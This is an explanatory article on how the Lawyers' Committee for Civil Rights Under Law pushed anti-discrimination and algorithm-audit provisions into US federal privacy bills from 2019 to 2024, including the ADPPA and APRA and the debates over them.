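# The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and civil rights provisions in federal privacy bills

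## Why a civil rights group took up privacy law, 2019 to early 2022

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (the Committee) is a nonpartisan U.S. racial justice organization. It dates from 1963, when President John F. Kennedy wanted lawyers in private practice to help fight racial discrimination. It works mainly on voting rights, fair housing, education, and economic and criminal justice. Its Digital Justice Initiative handles racial justice issues in technology and privacy. Since 2019, the Committee has pressed Congress to include rules against data-driven discrimination in a national privacy law. As far as the public record shows, none of the bills it backed has become law.

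The United States has privacy statutes for particular kinds of information, such as medical and credit records, but no single statute for the personal data that most companies hold. A comprehensive privacy law would set out what data companies may collect and why, what they must disclose, and what rights people have over their data, usually to see, correct and delete it. Most proposals make the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the primary enforcer, since it already polices unfair and deceptive business practices in most industries.

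Every such bill raises the questions of whether federal law should preempt, or displace, state law and whether to include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation instead of waiting for a government agency to do it. The Committee explained in *Online Privacy Rights* that it wanted state civil rights and privacy laws left standing. It also wanted a private right of action, arguing that marginalized communities have historically been unable to rely on government officials to protect their rights. Congressional committees often settle a bill's text on such points at a markup, the meeting where they amend the bill and vote on whether to advance it.

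### From privacy to civil rights

Kristen Clarke, then the Committee's executive director, and David Brody, its lawyer for privacy and technology, called for an "online Civil Rights Act" in a newspaper article in August 2018. The slogan that privacy rights are civil rights followed, and Brody used it in a March 2019 post for Free Press, written with Gaurav Laroia of the advocacy group Free Press Action. Brody (2022) made the argument most fully in *Statement of David Brody*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that June.

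The argument is that companies gather personal data and feed it to algorithms that help decide who sees a job advertisement, who gets a mortgage and at what rate, and what price a shopper pays. Those decisions can disadvantage people by race or sex, intentionally or not. Existing civil rights statutes, which Congress wrote with landlords, employers and lunch counters in mind, do not cover all such decisions. Brody also connected the idea to an older case, quoting *NAACP v. Alabama*. In that 1958 decision, the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP to hand over its membership list, and it tied privacy to freedom of association.

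Even if all three steps are right, Congress could close the gaps by amending the civil rights statutes one at a time. Brody argued for using privacy law because, he said, the common denominator of his examples was "sloppy or abusive use of personal data". A rule on data use would apply across industries, regardless of how a company describes itself.

The argument depends on the distinction in discrimination law between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer accepts applications from anyone but hires only white applicants. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

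*The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains the second kind with the example of a warehouse that hires only people who can lift 50 pounds. A woman who fails the requirement must first show, usually with statistics, that it disproportionately disqualifies women. The employer can then raise what lawyers call the business-necessity defense, arguing that the job requires this strength because workers move heavy boxes all day. The woman can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer just as well, such as a lower limit if most packages weigh under 25 pounds.

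The second kind of claim matters more for algorithms because intent is hard to find. A model trained on past decisions can reproduce an unintended bias, and a plaintiff who has to prove intent will usually lose. Under the second kind of claim, the plaintiff only has to prove an unjustified effect and can look for it in the model's outputs.

### The gaps, checked against the statutes

Brody told the subcommittee that federal law would let an online business charge women higher prices or refuse to sell to Christians. He cited two statutes. Section 1981 of title 42 of the US Code guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. It covers race, which the Supreme Court reads broadly enough to include Jews and other groups that nineteenth-century legislators considered races, but it does not cover sex. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers religion but not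 sex, and it applies to hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places. Congress has never amended it to cover online commerce, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Addressing the Intersection of Civil Rights and Privacy* points out.

So the example holds for an ordinary online shop, but not for everything sold online. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to price loans by sex, and the Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to set rents by sex. Some states go further than Congress. California, for example, bars sex discrimination by almost every kind of business. A federal law that preempted such statutes could leave some shoppers with less protection than before.

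His other example was recruitment. Title VII of the 1964 Act, the main job discrimination law, covers employers, unions and employment agencies, and defines an agency as someone who regularly undertakes to procure workers for an employer. According to Brody, a company outside that definition could use a discriminatory algorithm to pick which workers to target for recruitment. That seems a fair reading, but the gap is narrower than it sounds, because Title VII still covers the employer who uses the tool. There may be no claim against the company that built it, and a person who never saw the job advertisement is unlikely to know there was anyone to sue. Whether Title VII covers such companies is also contested. When Brookings published its commentary, the software company Workday was defending a lawsuit over alleged race, age and disability discrimination by its screening product.

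Nine federal agencies took the opposite position in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), declaring that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". On that principle, a lender does not escape the law by using software. But the principle does not resolve Brody's example of the online shop, because a statute that does not cover a human shopkeeper who charges women more does not cover an algorithm that does the same.

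The larger gap concerns disparate impact. Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act all allow such claims, but according to Brookings, no freestanding federal statute allows them for public accommodations, health care or the sale of goods and services. The FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, had tried to fill part of this gap with their general powers over unfair practices, but a federal judge in Texas ruled that the CFPB's power did not extend to discrimination. Such enforcement also depends on who runs the agencies, and the federal government has since retreated from disparate impact.

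### The evidence in the testimony

By the time Brody testified again in April 2024, the Committee's evidence filled a 43-page appendix with 255 footnotes (Brody 2024).

The first is a University of California, Berkeley, study of mortgage lending, which Brody cited for the claim that Black and Latino borrowers pay $250 million to $500 million a year in extra interest. He added that machine learning algorithms commonly drive such disparities. The study covers loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, guarantee against default. The two companies price that risk with a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the house. Because the lender does not bear the risk, differences in interest rates between borrowers in the same cell of the grid should not reflect their odds of defaulting.

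The study's findings on algorithms are less helpful to Brody. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a March 2018 draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, found that traditional lenders and online "FinTech" lenders both charged minority borrowers about 0.08 percentage points more on loans to buy a home. A later version, summarized in The MReport's *Are Algorithms Biased?*, put the gap at 0.053 points for FinTech lenders and 0.056 for lenders as a whole. The published paper, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), appeared before Brody testified. It raised the estimated yearly cost to over $450 million and added loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). FinTech lenders' disparities were similar to other lenders' on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, and lower on some of the FHA loans. This is evidence that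 borrowers of equal risk paid unequal rates, but not that algorithms caused the gap.

Researchers also dispute the gap itself. The price of a mortgage consists of the interest rate, the fees, and the "discount points" that a borrower can pay up front to lower the rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, had data on all three. They too found higher interest rates for minority borrowers, but differences in points offset them, and total fees did not differ. Lenders seemed to offer everyone the same options, and minority borrowers more often chose a higher rate with a smaller upfront payment. If that holds generally, comparing interest rates alone overstates the harm.

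The Facebook evidence is stronger. Part of it concerns targeting, where the advertiser chooses the audience. ProPublica reporters showed in 2016 that they could buy housing advertisements that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and in March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination. The other part concerns delivery, where Facebook's system chooses which members of that audience see the advertisement. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested delivery by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, keeping the targeting identical and varying the content. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

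To test whether users had caused this by clicking on what interested them, the researchers made the pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a machine could still read the image. Delivery still differed with the hidden picture, which suggests that Facebook classified the images automatically. Budget also affected delivery. The same advertisement reached an audience more than 55% male when the budget was very low and less than 45% male when it was high. Ali and colleagues cautioned that they had measured only their own advertisements and could not draw conclusions about housing or job advertisements in general.

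Brody also cited a résumé-screening tool that Amazon trained on ten years of past applications. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and the company scrapped it in 2017. Brody's source was a Reuters report, and he gave no figure for how many applicants the tool affected. The example illustrates the mechanism very well, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

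All three cases come from housing, credit and employment, where federal law already forbids both kinds of discrimination. They support the demand that companies test their systems, because outsiders found it so hard to see what was happening, but they give less support to the claim that the law has gaps. For retail, where the gap is widest, Brody relied on a 2012 newspaper investigation of websites that varied prices based partly on a shopper's distance from rival stores.

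### The model bill and what came after it

On March 11, 2019, the Committee and Free Press Action released a model bill for Congress (Free Press, 2019). Its central section borrows from the Fair Housing Act, according to the Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* (2019). The bill, *The Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act of 2019* (Lawyers' Committee, 2019), would have made it unlawful to process personal information in a way that discriminates in housing, employment, credit, insurance or education. It also redefined a place of public accommodation to include any business that offers goods or services to the public over the internet. The bill would have covered both of Brody's later examples, the online shop because of that definition and the recruitment tool because the ban on job discrimination applied to whoever processed the data.

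The model bill followed the three stages of a disparate impact case but added a presumption about machine learning. Plaintiffs normally have to identify which component of a practice causes the harm. Under the bill, a machine learning algorithm would be presumed impossible to separate into components for that purpose unless the company proved otherwise. Companies above a small-business threshold would have to audit their data practices for discrimination every year, and could use personal data to test themselves or to advertise fairly to underrepresented groups. The bill would also ban using personal data to deceive or intimidate voters.

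The FTC, the states, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and private parties could all sue to enforce the Act. A private plaintiff could recover $16,500 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever was greater, and each person whose data a company misused counted as a separate violation. If an algorithm wronged 10,000 people, damages at $16,500 each would total $165 million before any punitive damages. The Act would preempt a state law only if the FTC determined, case by case, that the two were inconsistent.

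Senator Maria Cantwell and three other Democrats introduced the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act that November, and the Committee welcomed it the same day, as Common Dreams (2019) reported. The bill would have banned discriminatory data use, required yearly impact assessments of algorithms (a company's written review of how a system works and whom it may harm), and created a private right of action with damages of up to $1,000 per violation per day. It was milder than the model bill, partly because it left out insurance and did not explicitly extend public accommodations law to online sellers, so the shop that charges women more might still have escaped liability. The main Republican proposal in the Senate, the SAFE DATA Act, would have done much less than either bill. It would have had the FTC study algorithms and pass information about possible violations to agencies with the power to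 act.

The wording of these texts suggests that the model bill shaped them, or at least that they share a source with it. Both the model bill and Cantwell's bill apply to "advertising, marketing, soliciting, offering, selling, leasing, licensing, renting, or otherwise commercially contracting for" opportunities, with the same verbs in the same order. Both also protect "biometric information" and lawful source of income, which are unusual in a list of protected traits. The Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act of 2021, which Brody praised in Common Dreams (2021), defines online public accommodations in nearly the same words as the model bill.

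It is harder to say who carried the language from one text to the other. The Committee states in *Privacy Legislation and Regulation* that it routinely works with Congress to craft bills, but it doesn't name specific clauses. Free Press Action linked the model bill to two more 2019 proposals in *The Eshoo-Lofgren Online Privacy Act Recognizes That Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights* (2019) and *The Privacy Bill of Rights Act Protects People*, but as the model bill's co-author it had a stake in the connection. Shared phrases can also come from older statutes. For example, "otherwise make unavailable" is Fair Housing Act language that any civil rights lawyer might use.

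The Committee also pressed Congress through coalitions, leading letters in February and April 2019. On May 26, 2022, it and 58 other organizations wrote to congressional leaders asking for a comprehensive privacy law "that Safeguards Civil Rights Online". Nineteen days later, Brody testified about a bipartisan bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, before the House subcommittee. He found the bill promising apart from its narrow private right of action.

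## The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022

The bill that Brody discussed on June 14, 2022 was still a draft. Representatives Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had released it on June 3 with Senator Roger Wicker, according to Tiber Creek Group's *House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2022). On June 21 the House sponsors introduced it as H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). Unlike earlier bills, it would both let individuals sue, which mainly Democrats had wanted, and preempt most state privacy laws, which mainly Republicans had wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022).

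Section 207 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) contains the civil rights rules. This is the version that the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported to the full House after members amended the bill in June and July.

### The ban on discriminatory data use

The central rule applies to companies, nonprofits and their service providers, whatever their size. They may not collect, process or transfer covered data in a way that discriminates by race, color, religion, sex, national origin or disability when they provide goods or services, or that "otherwise makes unavailable" their equal enjoyment on any of those grounds. Covered data is roughly any information that someone could link to a person or a device. Under this rule, the online shop in Brody's testimony could no longer use customers' data to charge women more or to turn away Christians.

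The list of six characteristics is narrower than the one in the Committee's model bill. It leaves out biometric information and source of income, for instance. It also does not include age or sexual orientation, although the Congressional Research Service gives sexual orientation as an example of a protected trait. The likely reason is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 case in which the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. *House Report 117-669*, the official explanation of the bill, cites that case.

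It is unclear whether the ban covers disparate impact, and much of its value against biased algorithms depended on that. In 2015 the Supreme Court relied partly on the Fair Housing Act's words "otherwise make unavailable" when it held that the Act allows disparate impact claims. A company's lawyers could reply that Congress used the words "disparate impact" later in section 207 but left them out of the ban. The House report describes the ban only as in line with current Supreme Court precedent, which does not settle the question.

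The ban is also weaker on employment than the model bill, which expressly covered it. The ADPPA's definition of covered data excludes information that an employer collects from its own job applicants and uses only in connection with their applications, so Amazon's résumé tool would probably have escaped the ban. A recruitment firm that searches for people who have not yet applied would be using covered data, but a court would have to decide whether a job lead is a "service" to the worker.

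The ban has three exceptions. Companies may use data to test themselves for unlawful discrimination or to diversify a pool of applicants, participants or customers, and private clubs are exempt, an exception that comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The self-testing exception may be narrower than it looks, because Section 207 does not lift the bill's restrictions on sensitive data, which includes race and religion. A company may collect or process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a service that the person requested or for certain listed purposes. A company that wanted to ask customers their race to test its system would still need a listed purpose, perhaps compliance with a legal obligation.

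The FTC and the states could enforce the ban, and so could individuals after a delay. The FTC would also have to send information it obtained about a possible violation to any federal agency with the power to act, as far as federal law allowed, and report to Congress each year on what it had sent. The Republican SAFE DATA Act had relied on such referrals, while the ADPPA would add them to a ban that the FTC could enforce itself.

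### The two duties on algorithms

Section 207 also regulates covered algorithms, which the bill defines as processes that use machine learning, or techniques of similar or greater complexity, to make decisions about covered data or help people make them. The definition also includes systems that rank or recommend content. A simple cutoff, such as a minimum credit score, would probably fall outside the definition, though the ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

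The impact assessment covers algorithms already in use. It would be required only of large data holders, which are companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue that handle the covered data of more than 5 million people or devices and the sensitive data of more than 200,000. Such a company would have to conduct an assessment if it used a covered algorithm in a way that posed a "consequential risk of harm" to a person or group. The bill does not define that phrase. The first assessment would be due within two years of enactment, and another would be due every year after that. The FTC could write rules that let companies exclude low-risk algorithms.

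The design evaluation comes before deployment and applies to companies of any size. Any company or service provider that knowingly develops an algorithm to further a "consequential decision" would have to review the algorithm's design, structure, inputs and training data to reduce the risk of harm. A small firm that built a pricing model for insurers would have to evaluate it, even though the firm was far too small to need an annual assessment. The bill does not define a consequential decision or list what an evaluation must contain. *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*, an advocacy article from The Nexus of Privacy, dismissed the evaluations as too vague to have much effect.

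Companies would have to send each assessment or evaluation to the FTC within 30 days of finishing it, and to Congress on request. Publishing a summary would be optional, so the public might see nothing. Companies could also redact trade secrets and other confidential information.

The bill also limits how the FTC could use the filings. The agency could use them to enforce the ADPPA and existing consent orders, and for a study it would have to submit to Congress on how to assess algorithms and reduce their harms. It could not build a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on a lender's filing alone. It is unclear whether the FTC could forward a filing to another agency, because the duty to refer evidence of discrimination conflicts with the limit on use.

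### A worked example

Suppose a nonbank mortgage company is a large data holder, and its model approves 60% of applicants from one racial group and 42% from another. The bill mainly covers businesses under the FTC's authority, and banks are not among them. Refusing someone a home loan would very likely count as a consequential risk of harm, so the company would have to write a six-part assessment every year.

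| Required content | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Design process and methods | We trained a model on past loans to predict default, then checked it on loans it had not seen. |
| Purpose and proposed uses | The model helps our staff approve or refuse mortgage applications. |
| Data, including inputs and training data | It uses income, debts and credit history. We trained it on ten years of our own loans. |
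| Outputs | It produces a risk score from 1 to 100. |
| Necessity and proportionality | It predicts default better than our old scorecard, and it needs each of these inputs to do so. |
| Steps to mitigate potential harms | We removed zip codes, which can stand in for race, and will review the model again in six months. |

Most of the civil rights content is in the last part. The company's account of its steps would have to cover harms to people under 17, and harms related to public accommodations or to housing, education, employment, health care, insurance and credit. It would also have to cover disparate impact on the basis of any of the six protected characteristics or political party registration.

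In this example, the second group's approval rate of 42% is 18 percentage points below the first group's 60%, and the ratio between them is 70%. Under a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. The ADPPA has no equivalent rule and would not require the company to raise the 42% to 48%, which would satisfy the 80% rule, or to any other figure.

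The bill also leaves open whether the gap is a disparate impact, because it does not define the term or mention the business-necessity defense. If applicants in the second group had more debt on average, the company could write that the gap reflected their ability to repay, and the bill gives the FTC no test for judging that answer. The company might not have to disclose the two approval rates, since its entry on outputs could list only the risk score.

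It could also argue that it did not have to do an assessment. The ADPPA treats a financial company that complies with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the industry's existing privacy law, as meeting the bill's "related requirements" for the same data. The argument seems weak, because that act's privacy rules cover notices and the sharing of customer records and have little to do with bias. But the bill does not specify which requirements are related, and leaves that to FTC guidance.

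Brody told the House subcommittee that companies would have to "explicitly test for disparate impacts". The reported bill requires a company only to describe the steps it has taken or will take to mitigate disparate impact. This implies some testing, since a company can hardly reduce a gap it has not measured, but the mortgage company could report that it had removed zip codes without reporting whether the gap shrank. Brody was describing the June draft, but the Lawyers' Committee repeated in July that the revised bill required testing for bias.

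### The right to sue and the July revision

Brody expected the bill's ban to stop companies from targeting or delivering advertisements by race, sex or religion, and to apply to biased facial recognition in commercial use. He also hoped that social media recommendation systems would treat creators of color more fairly. He welcomed the bill's data minimization rule, which would limit companies to the data they reasonably need for a service or another permitted purpose. He thought this was better than letting companies do anything a customer had agreed to in a long privacy notice.

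He objected mainly to the private right of action, which he called "weak and difficult to enforce". Individuals could not sue until four years after the law took effect. They could then obtain compensation for actual losses, court orders and legal costs, but not punitive damages or a fixed sum per violation, awards that deter the worst offenders. A person who complained to a company without including a particular sentence in the first message would forfeit the claim. Nobody could sue over data minimization, which he considered the core protection for consumers.

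He also objected to a ban on asking a company for money before certain conditions were met. He said that, read literally, the ban would stop customers from requesting refunds and businesses from invoicing each other.

The July revision fixed some of these problems. The reported bill cut the wait to two years after the law took effect. Because that would happen 180 days after enactment, the first suits could come about two and a half years after the president signed it. The bill still required the sentence, but only in letters in which a lawyer alleged a violation and asked for payment, and someone whose case a court dismissed over the omission could correct it and continue. The bill also limited the ban on early requests for money to certain letters from lawyers.

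The Committee's other two complaints still applied. The remedies were still limited to compensation, court orders and costs, far less than the $16,500 per violation in the Committee's model bill. Individuals still could not sue over the general data minimization rule, though they could sue over the stricter limits on sensitive data. They also could not sue over either algorithm duty, so an applicant whom the mortgage company refused could bring a discrimination claim under section 207 but could not sue the company for skipping its assessment. The smallest companies were exempt from all private suits.

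The Committee endorsed the bill twice. The first time, before the July revision, it urged Congress to keep strengthening the bill but called its enforcement "reasonable", a more favorable judgment than Brody had given in his testimony. The second time, in the week of the July markup, it welcomed the shorter wait and a change that would prevent officials hostile to civil rights from blocking suits. Under the reported bill, a person must notify the FTC and the state attorney general before suing. Both have 60 days to decide whether to join the case, but neither can stop it.

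### Outside auditors and service providers

The Nexus of Privacy objected that the July text had removed a requirement for independent outside auditors or researchers to carry out the impact assessments. The reported bill contains no such requirement, so companies could assess themselves. That is a serious weakness when the filings may never become public. The article quoted the law professor Andrew Selbst, who wrote that relying on companies' good faith moves compliance "from enforcement to encouragement". This slightly overstates the problem with the ADPPA, since the FTC or a state could still take a company to court for filing nothing, though it would be much harder to win a case over an assessment that was complete but uninformative.

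The article's other objection, that the bill exempted government contractors and other service providers from the assessments, does not match the reported text. The bill defines large data holders to include service providers, and service providers to include contractors that handle data for government bodies. The design evaluation requirement also expressly names service providers. The misunderstanding may come from a separate clause that excludes government contractors from the definition of "covered entity". The article also called for whistleblower protections and a right to opt out of automated decisions.

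### The vote and the dispute with California

On July 20, 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53 to 2 to send the bill to the full House. The Nexus of Privacy called the vote a huge milestone for the principle that privacy is a civil right. That may overstate the vote's significance, because members were voting on the whole bill, and the record does not show how many would have supported section 207 on its own. Still, almost every Republican on the committee was willing to accept the section as part of a larger bargain.

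Both votes against came from California members. California had its own comprehensive privacy law, which voters had strengthened in 2020, and the ADPPA would have displaced much of it. The Congressional Research Service reported that the state's attorney general and nine others wrote to Congress that federal law should set minimum privacy rights and let states add to them in response to changes in technology. California's governor, legislative leaders and privacy agency also sent letters.

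The Committee argued that the bill's civil rights protections were stronger than those in any state privacy law, including California's. It cited the ban on discrimination, the algorithm rules, and individuals' right to sue over civil rights and privacy violations. This seems fair as a comparison between privacy laws, apart from the overstatement about testing. It leaves out California's separate civil rights law, but the bill expressly preserved state civil rights laws, along with Illinois's law on biometric data and Californians' right to sue over data breaches. The bill also let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law.

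None of this answered the attorneys general, because a federal law stronger than California's in 2022 could still prevent the state from passing a stronger one in 2025. The bill also did not define "civil rights law," so courts might have had to decide whether a future state law on biased algorithms was a civil rights law, which would survive, or a privacy law, which might not. The Committee had originally wanted to preserve both kinds of state law, but by endorsing the ADPPA it accepted the loss of many state privacy rules in return for national protections against discrimination.

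Other groups made the same choice. On August 25, forty-eight public interest organizations urged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, to move the bill forward, calling it a "meaningful compromise". She did not bring it to a vote. California's opposition probably contributed, but the bill also faced trouble in the Senate, where Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell had complained of "major enforcement holes". The bill died when that Congress ended, four days after the House Energy and Commerce Committee filed its report on December 30.

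## The American Privacy Rights Act and the removal of its civil rights section, 2024

Senator Cantwell, who had criticized the ADPPA's enforcement provisions, helped write its successor. On April 7, 2024, she and McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a discussion draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). House drafters changed the civil rights section when they revised the text in May, and removed it in a second revision in June.

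### The April draft

Section 13 of the April text of the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) repeated most of section 207 of the ADPPA. The ban on discriminatory data use protected the same six characteristics in almost the same words. As in the ADPPA, large data holders would have to write yearly impact assessments, and developers would have to evaluate an algorithm before deploying it. Both reviews would have to address disparate impact.

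The ADPPA had limited covered algorithms to machine learning and techniques of similar complexity. The April draft included any computational process that made or helped make a decision using covered data, so a spreadsheet that rejected everyone below a minimum credit score would be covered. The draft was narrower in other respects. It exempted small businesses unless they were handling data for someone else, and it allowed companies to advertise economic opportunities to "underrepresented populations or members of protected classes" without breaching the ban.

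A new provision, Section 14, would have required anyone who used a covered algorithm in a consequential decision to notify the people concerned, give them meaningful information about how it worked, and let them opt out. These decisions covered access to housing, employment, education, health care, insurance, credit or public accommodations, including offers made through advertisements. An applicant to the mortgage company in the earlier example could have opted out of evaluation by its model, although the draft did not specify who would evaluate the application instead. The Congressional Research Service (2024) listed this right among the bill's notable features, along with an immediate right to sue. The ADPPA would have made individuals wait two years before they could sue.

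### What Brody asked for

Brody testified about the draft on April 17. In his statement, published as *House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Lawyers' Committee*, he called the draft an "imperfect but needed bargain". He praised the opt-out and a ban on forcing people with discrimination claims into private arbitration.

Brody wanted Congress to delete the advertising exception, warning that it would permit "whites only" retail advertisements. The draft did not define "underrepresented", and an advertiser could combine traits until almost any audience fit the word. The drafters presumably had in mind something like a bank promoting business loans to Black owners, but the exception covered members of any protected class. Since everyone has a race and a sex, the wording supports Brody's reading.

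He also called the definition of a covered algorithm "critically broken" because it would cover any use of a computer. He proposed limiting it to technologies such as machine learning and to decisions that matter in people's lives. Under his proposal, developers and deployers would have separate duties, starting with a short check of whether harm was plausible. If it was not, they would have no further duties. Otherwise, an independent auditor would evaluate the algorithm, the deployer would measure disparate impacts every year, and the public and a federal regulator would see the results. Brody took this scheme from the Committee's newer model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act.

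He asked for a right to sue over data minimization and complained that the draft had dropped the ADPPA's right to sue over the handling of sensitive data. He also said the federal law must be at least as strong as the state laws it preempted.

### The May redraft

Section 113 of the May 21 redraft met several of these requests. It removed the advertising exception and narrowed the definition of a covered algorithm to machine learning and other advanced techniques that replace or substantially assist human judgment in a consequential decision. It gave developers and large data holders separate lists of what to review. It also required developers to give customers the information those customers needed for their own assessments, and it left the ban on discrimination unchanged.

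In other ways the redraft moved away from what the Committee wanted. It dropped the words "disparate impact" and instead had companies describe an algorithm's potential to harm "an individual or group of individuals on the basis of protected characteristics", and their steps to mitigate that harm. Harm to a group could include disparate impact, but a company could also read the phrase as covering only disparate treatment. The new definition of a consequential decision did not mention advertisements, so Facebook's delivery of job advertisements, the subject of some of the Committee's best evidence, might have escaped both kinds of review.

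The redraft also introduced outside auditors as an option. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* incorrectly reported that they were required. A large data holder could assess itself and send the result to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. If it hired an auditor, it only had to certify that the work was complete and keep the auditor's report for five years. A company that hired an auditor would therefore routinely give the government less information than one that assessed itself, though Congress could still ask for an assessment.

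People who opted out of an algorithm would now have the right to a human decision. A company could refuse if this was demonstrably impracticable for technological reasons or "prohibitively costly", which a lender with millions of applicants might well argue. The right would not begin until 90 days after the FTC issued guidance, which the agency would have up to two years to write.

### The June draft and H.R. 8818

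The June 20 draft omitted the civil rights section and the opt-out from consequential decisions. According to The Record, the two sections had filled 13 of the 174 pages in the May text. On June 25, McMorris Rodgers introduced H.R. 8818, which also lacked both sections, with Republican Gus Bilirakis and Democrats Frank Pallone and Jan Schakowsky.

| | April draft | May redraft | June 20 draft and H.R. 8818 |
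|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory data use | Six characteristics, with an advertising exception | Same ban, without the advertising exception | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, for large data holders; names disparate impact | At deployment and yearly; refers to harm to individuals or groups; auditor optional | None |
| Design evaluation | Before deployment, to reduce listed harms | Before deployment, with a list of required contents; auditor optional | None |
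| Opt-out from algorithms in major decisions | Yes, with no stated alternative | Human decision, unless impracticable or too costly | None |
| Data kept on a personal device | No special exemption | No special exemption | Exempt under four conditions |

Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) said in Nextgov/FCW's *House pivots on data privacy bill, removing algorithmic discrimination coverage* that the change removed one "tooth" and left most of the privacy rules in place. That is a fair description of the bill as a privacy law, but the remaining rules would not have stopped Brody's online shop from charging women more, as long as it obtained and used their data within the privacy limits.

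### The quota argument

In May, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, criticized the civil rights provisions in *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He argued that the April draft would push companies and universities into quotas by race and sex, and that Congress should cut sections 13 and 14.

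Baker began with section 13's list of harms, which included disparate impact. Developers had to evaluate their algorithms "to reduce the risk" of those harms, and Baker concluded that a company would have to reduce any disparate impact its algorithm caused. He was right about the provision's aim, but the draft required an evaluation and set no limit on the disparity that could remain afterward. He also claimed that an employer ranking lifeguard applicants by their swim test would have to adjust its spreadsheet until minority applicants scored the same as everyone else, but nothing in the text required that. Like the ADPPA, the draft excluded employers' data on their own job applicants, so the example probably fell outside section 13.

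Baker then argued that disparities are everywhere. He quoted the law professor Gail Heriot, who had promised $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could find a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. Heriot had not had to pay. Baker is probably right about raw statistical gaps, but employment law allows a business-necessity defense. Baker answered that the April draft recognized no such defense, and the draft did not mention one. A court might have read the defense into the draft, because "disparate impact" has an established meaning in civil rights law, but the drafters could have settled the question by adding a sentence.

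Baker's last step was to predict that companies would remove a gap in the easiest way, by adjusting results by group, which they could do out of sight while training a model. He cited a 1989 Supreme Court decision that warned of the same incentive in hiring. In a second post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, he added that the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, was advising designers to use "fairness constraints". The incentive and the techniques exist, but that doesn't establish that most companies would choose to use them.

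Existing law would also make that choice risky. In 1991, Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case that Baker cited for a concurring opinion, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than minority candidates. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

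Baker thought the draft would protect quotas from such lawsuits because its ban did not apply to self-testing or to "diversifying an applicant, participant, or customer pool". He expected Harvard to call its freshman class a participant pool. But those exceptions limited only the APRA's own ban, so a rejected applicant could still sue under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, one of the laws the Supreme Court relied on in 2023 when it ruled against Harvard's race-conscious admissions. The APRA could undo that decision only if a court found that it had implicitly repealed part of Title VI, and courts rarely read statutes that way.

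A more modest version of Baker's argument is more convincing. A company that must report every year on what it has done about disparate impact has a reason to reduce the disparities it reports, and outsiders would struggle to detect if its model adjusted results by group. Baker acknowledged in his second post that the May redraft had dropped much of the language he disliked, but he thought regulators could still interpret "harm" to a group as anything short of proportionate results. He proposed an amendment that would forbid using race, sex and similar traits to shape an algorithm's results, except to remedy proven discrimination, and then only with notice to anyone who lost out.

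The best reply from the bill's supporters is in Brody's testimony, which predates Baker's posts. Brody argued that algorithms often treat the lasting effects of discrimination as if they were a person's own traits. In those cases, the gap is partly an error, and correcting it makes the algorithm more accurate. Baker accepted a similar point about facial recognition, saying that better cameras and training data could largely overcome its problems with darker skin.

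The harder cases are gaps that remain even when a model is as accurate as possible, such as those that reflect real differences in applicants' debts. Ordinary disparate impact law handles these with its test of less discriminatory alternatives, which would not require a lender to accept a worse model. Neither draft included that test in section 13, although doing so would have answered much of Baker's objection.

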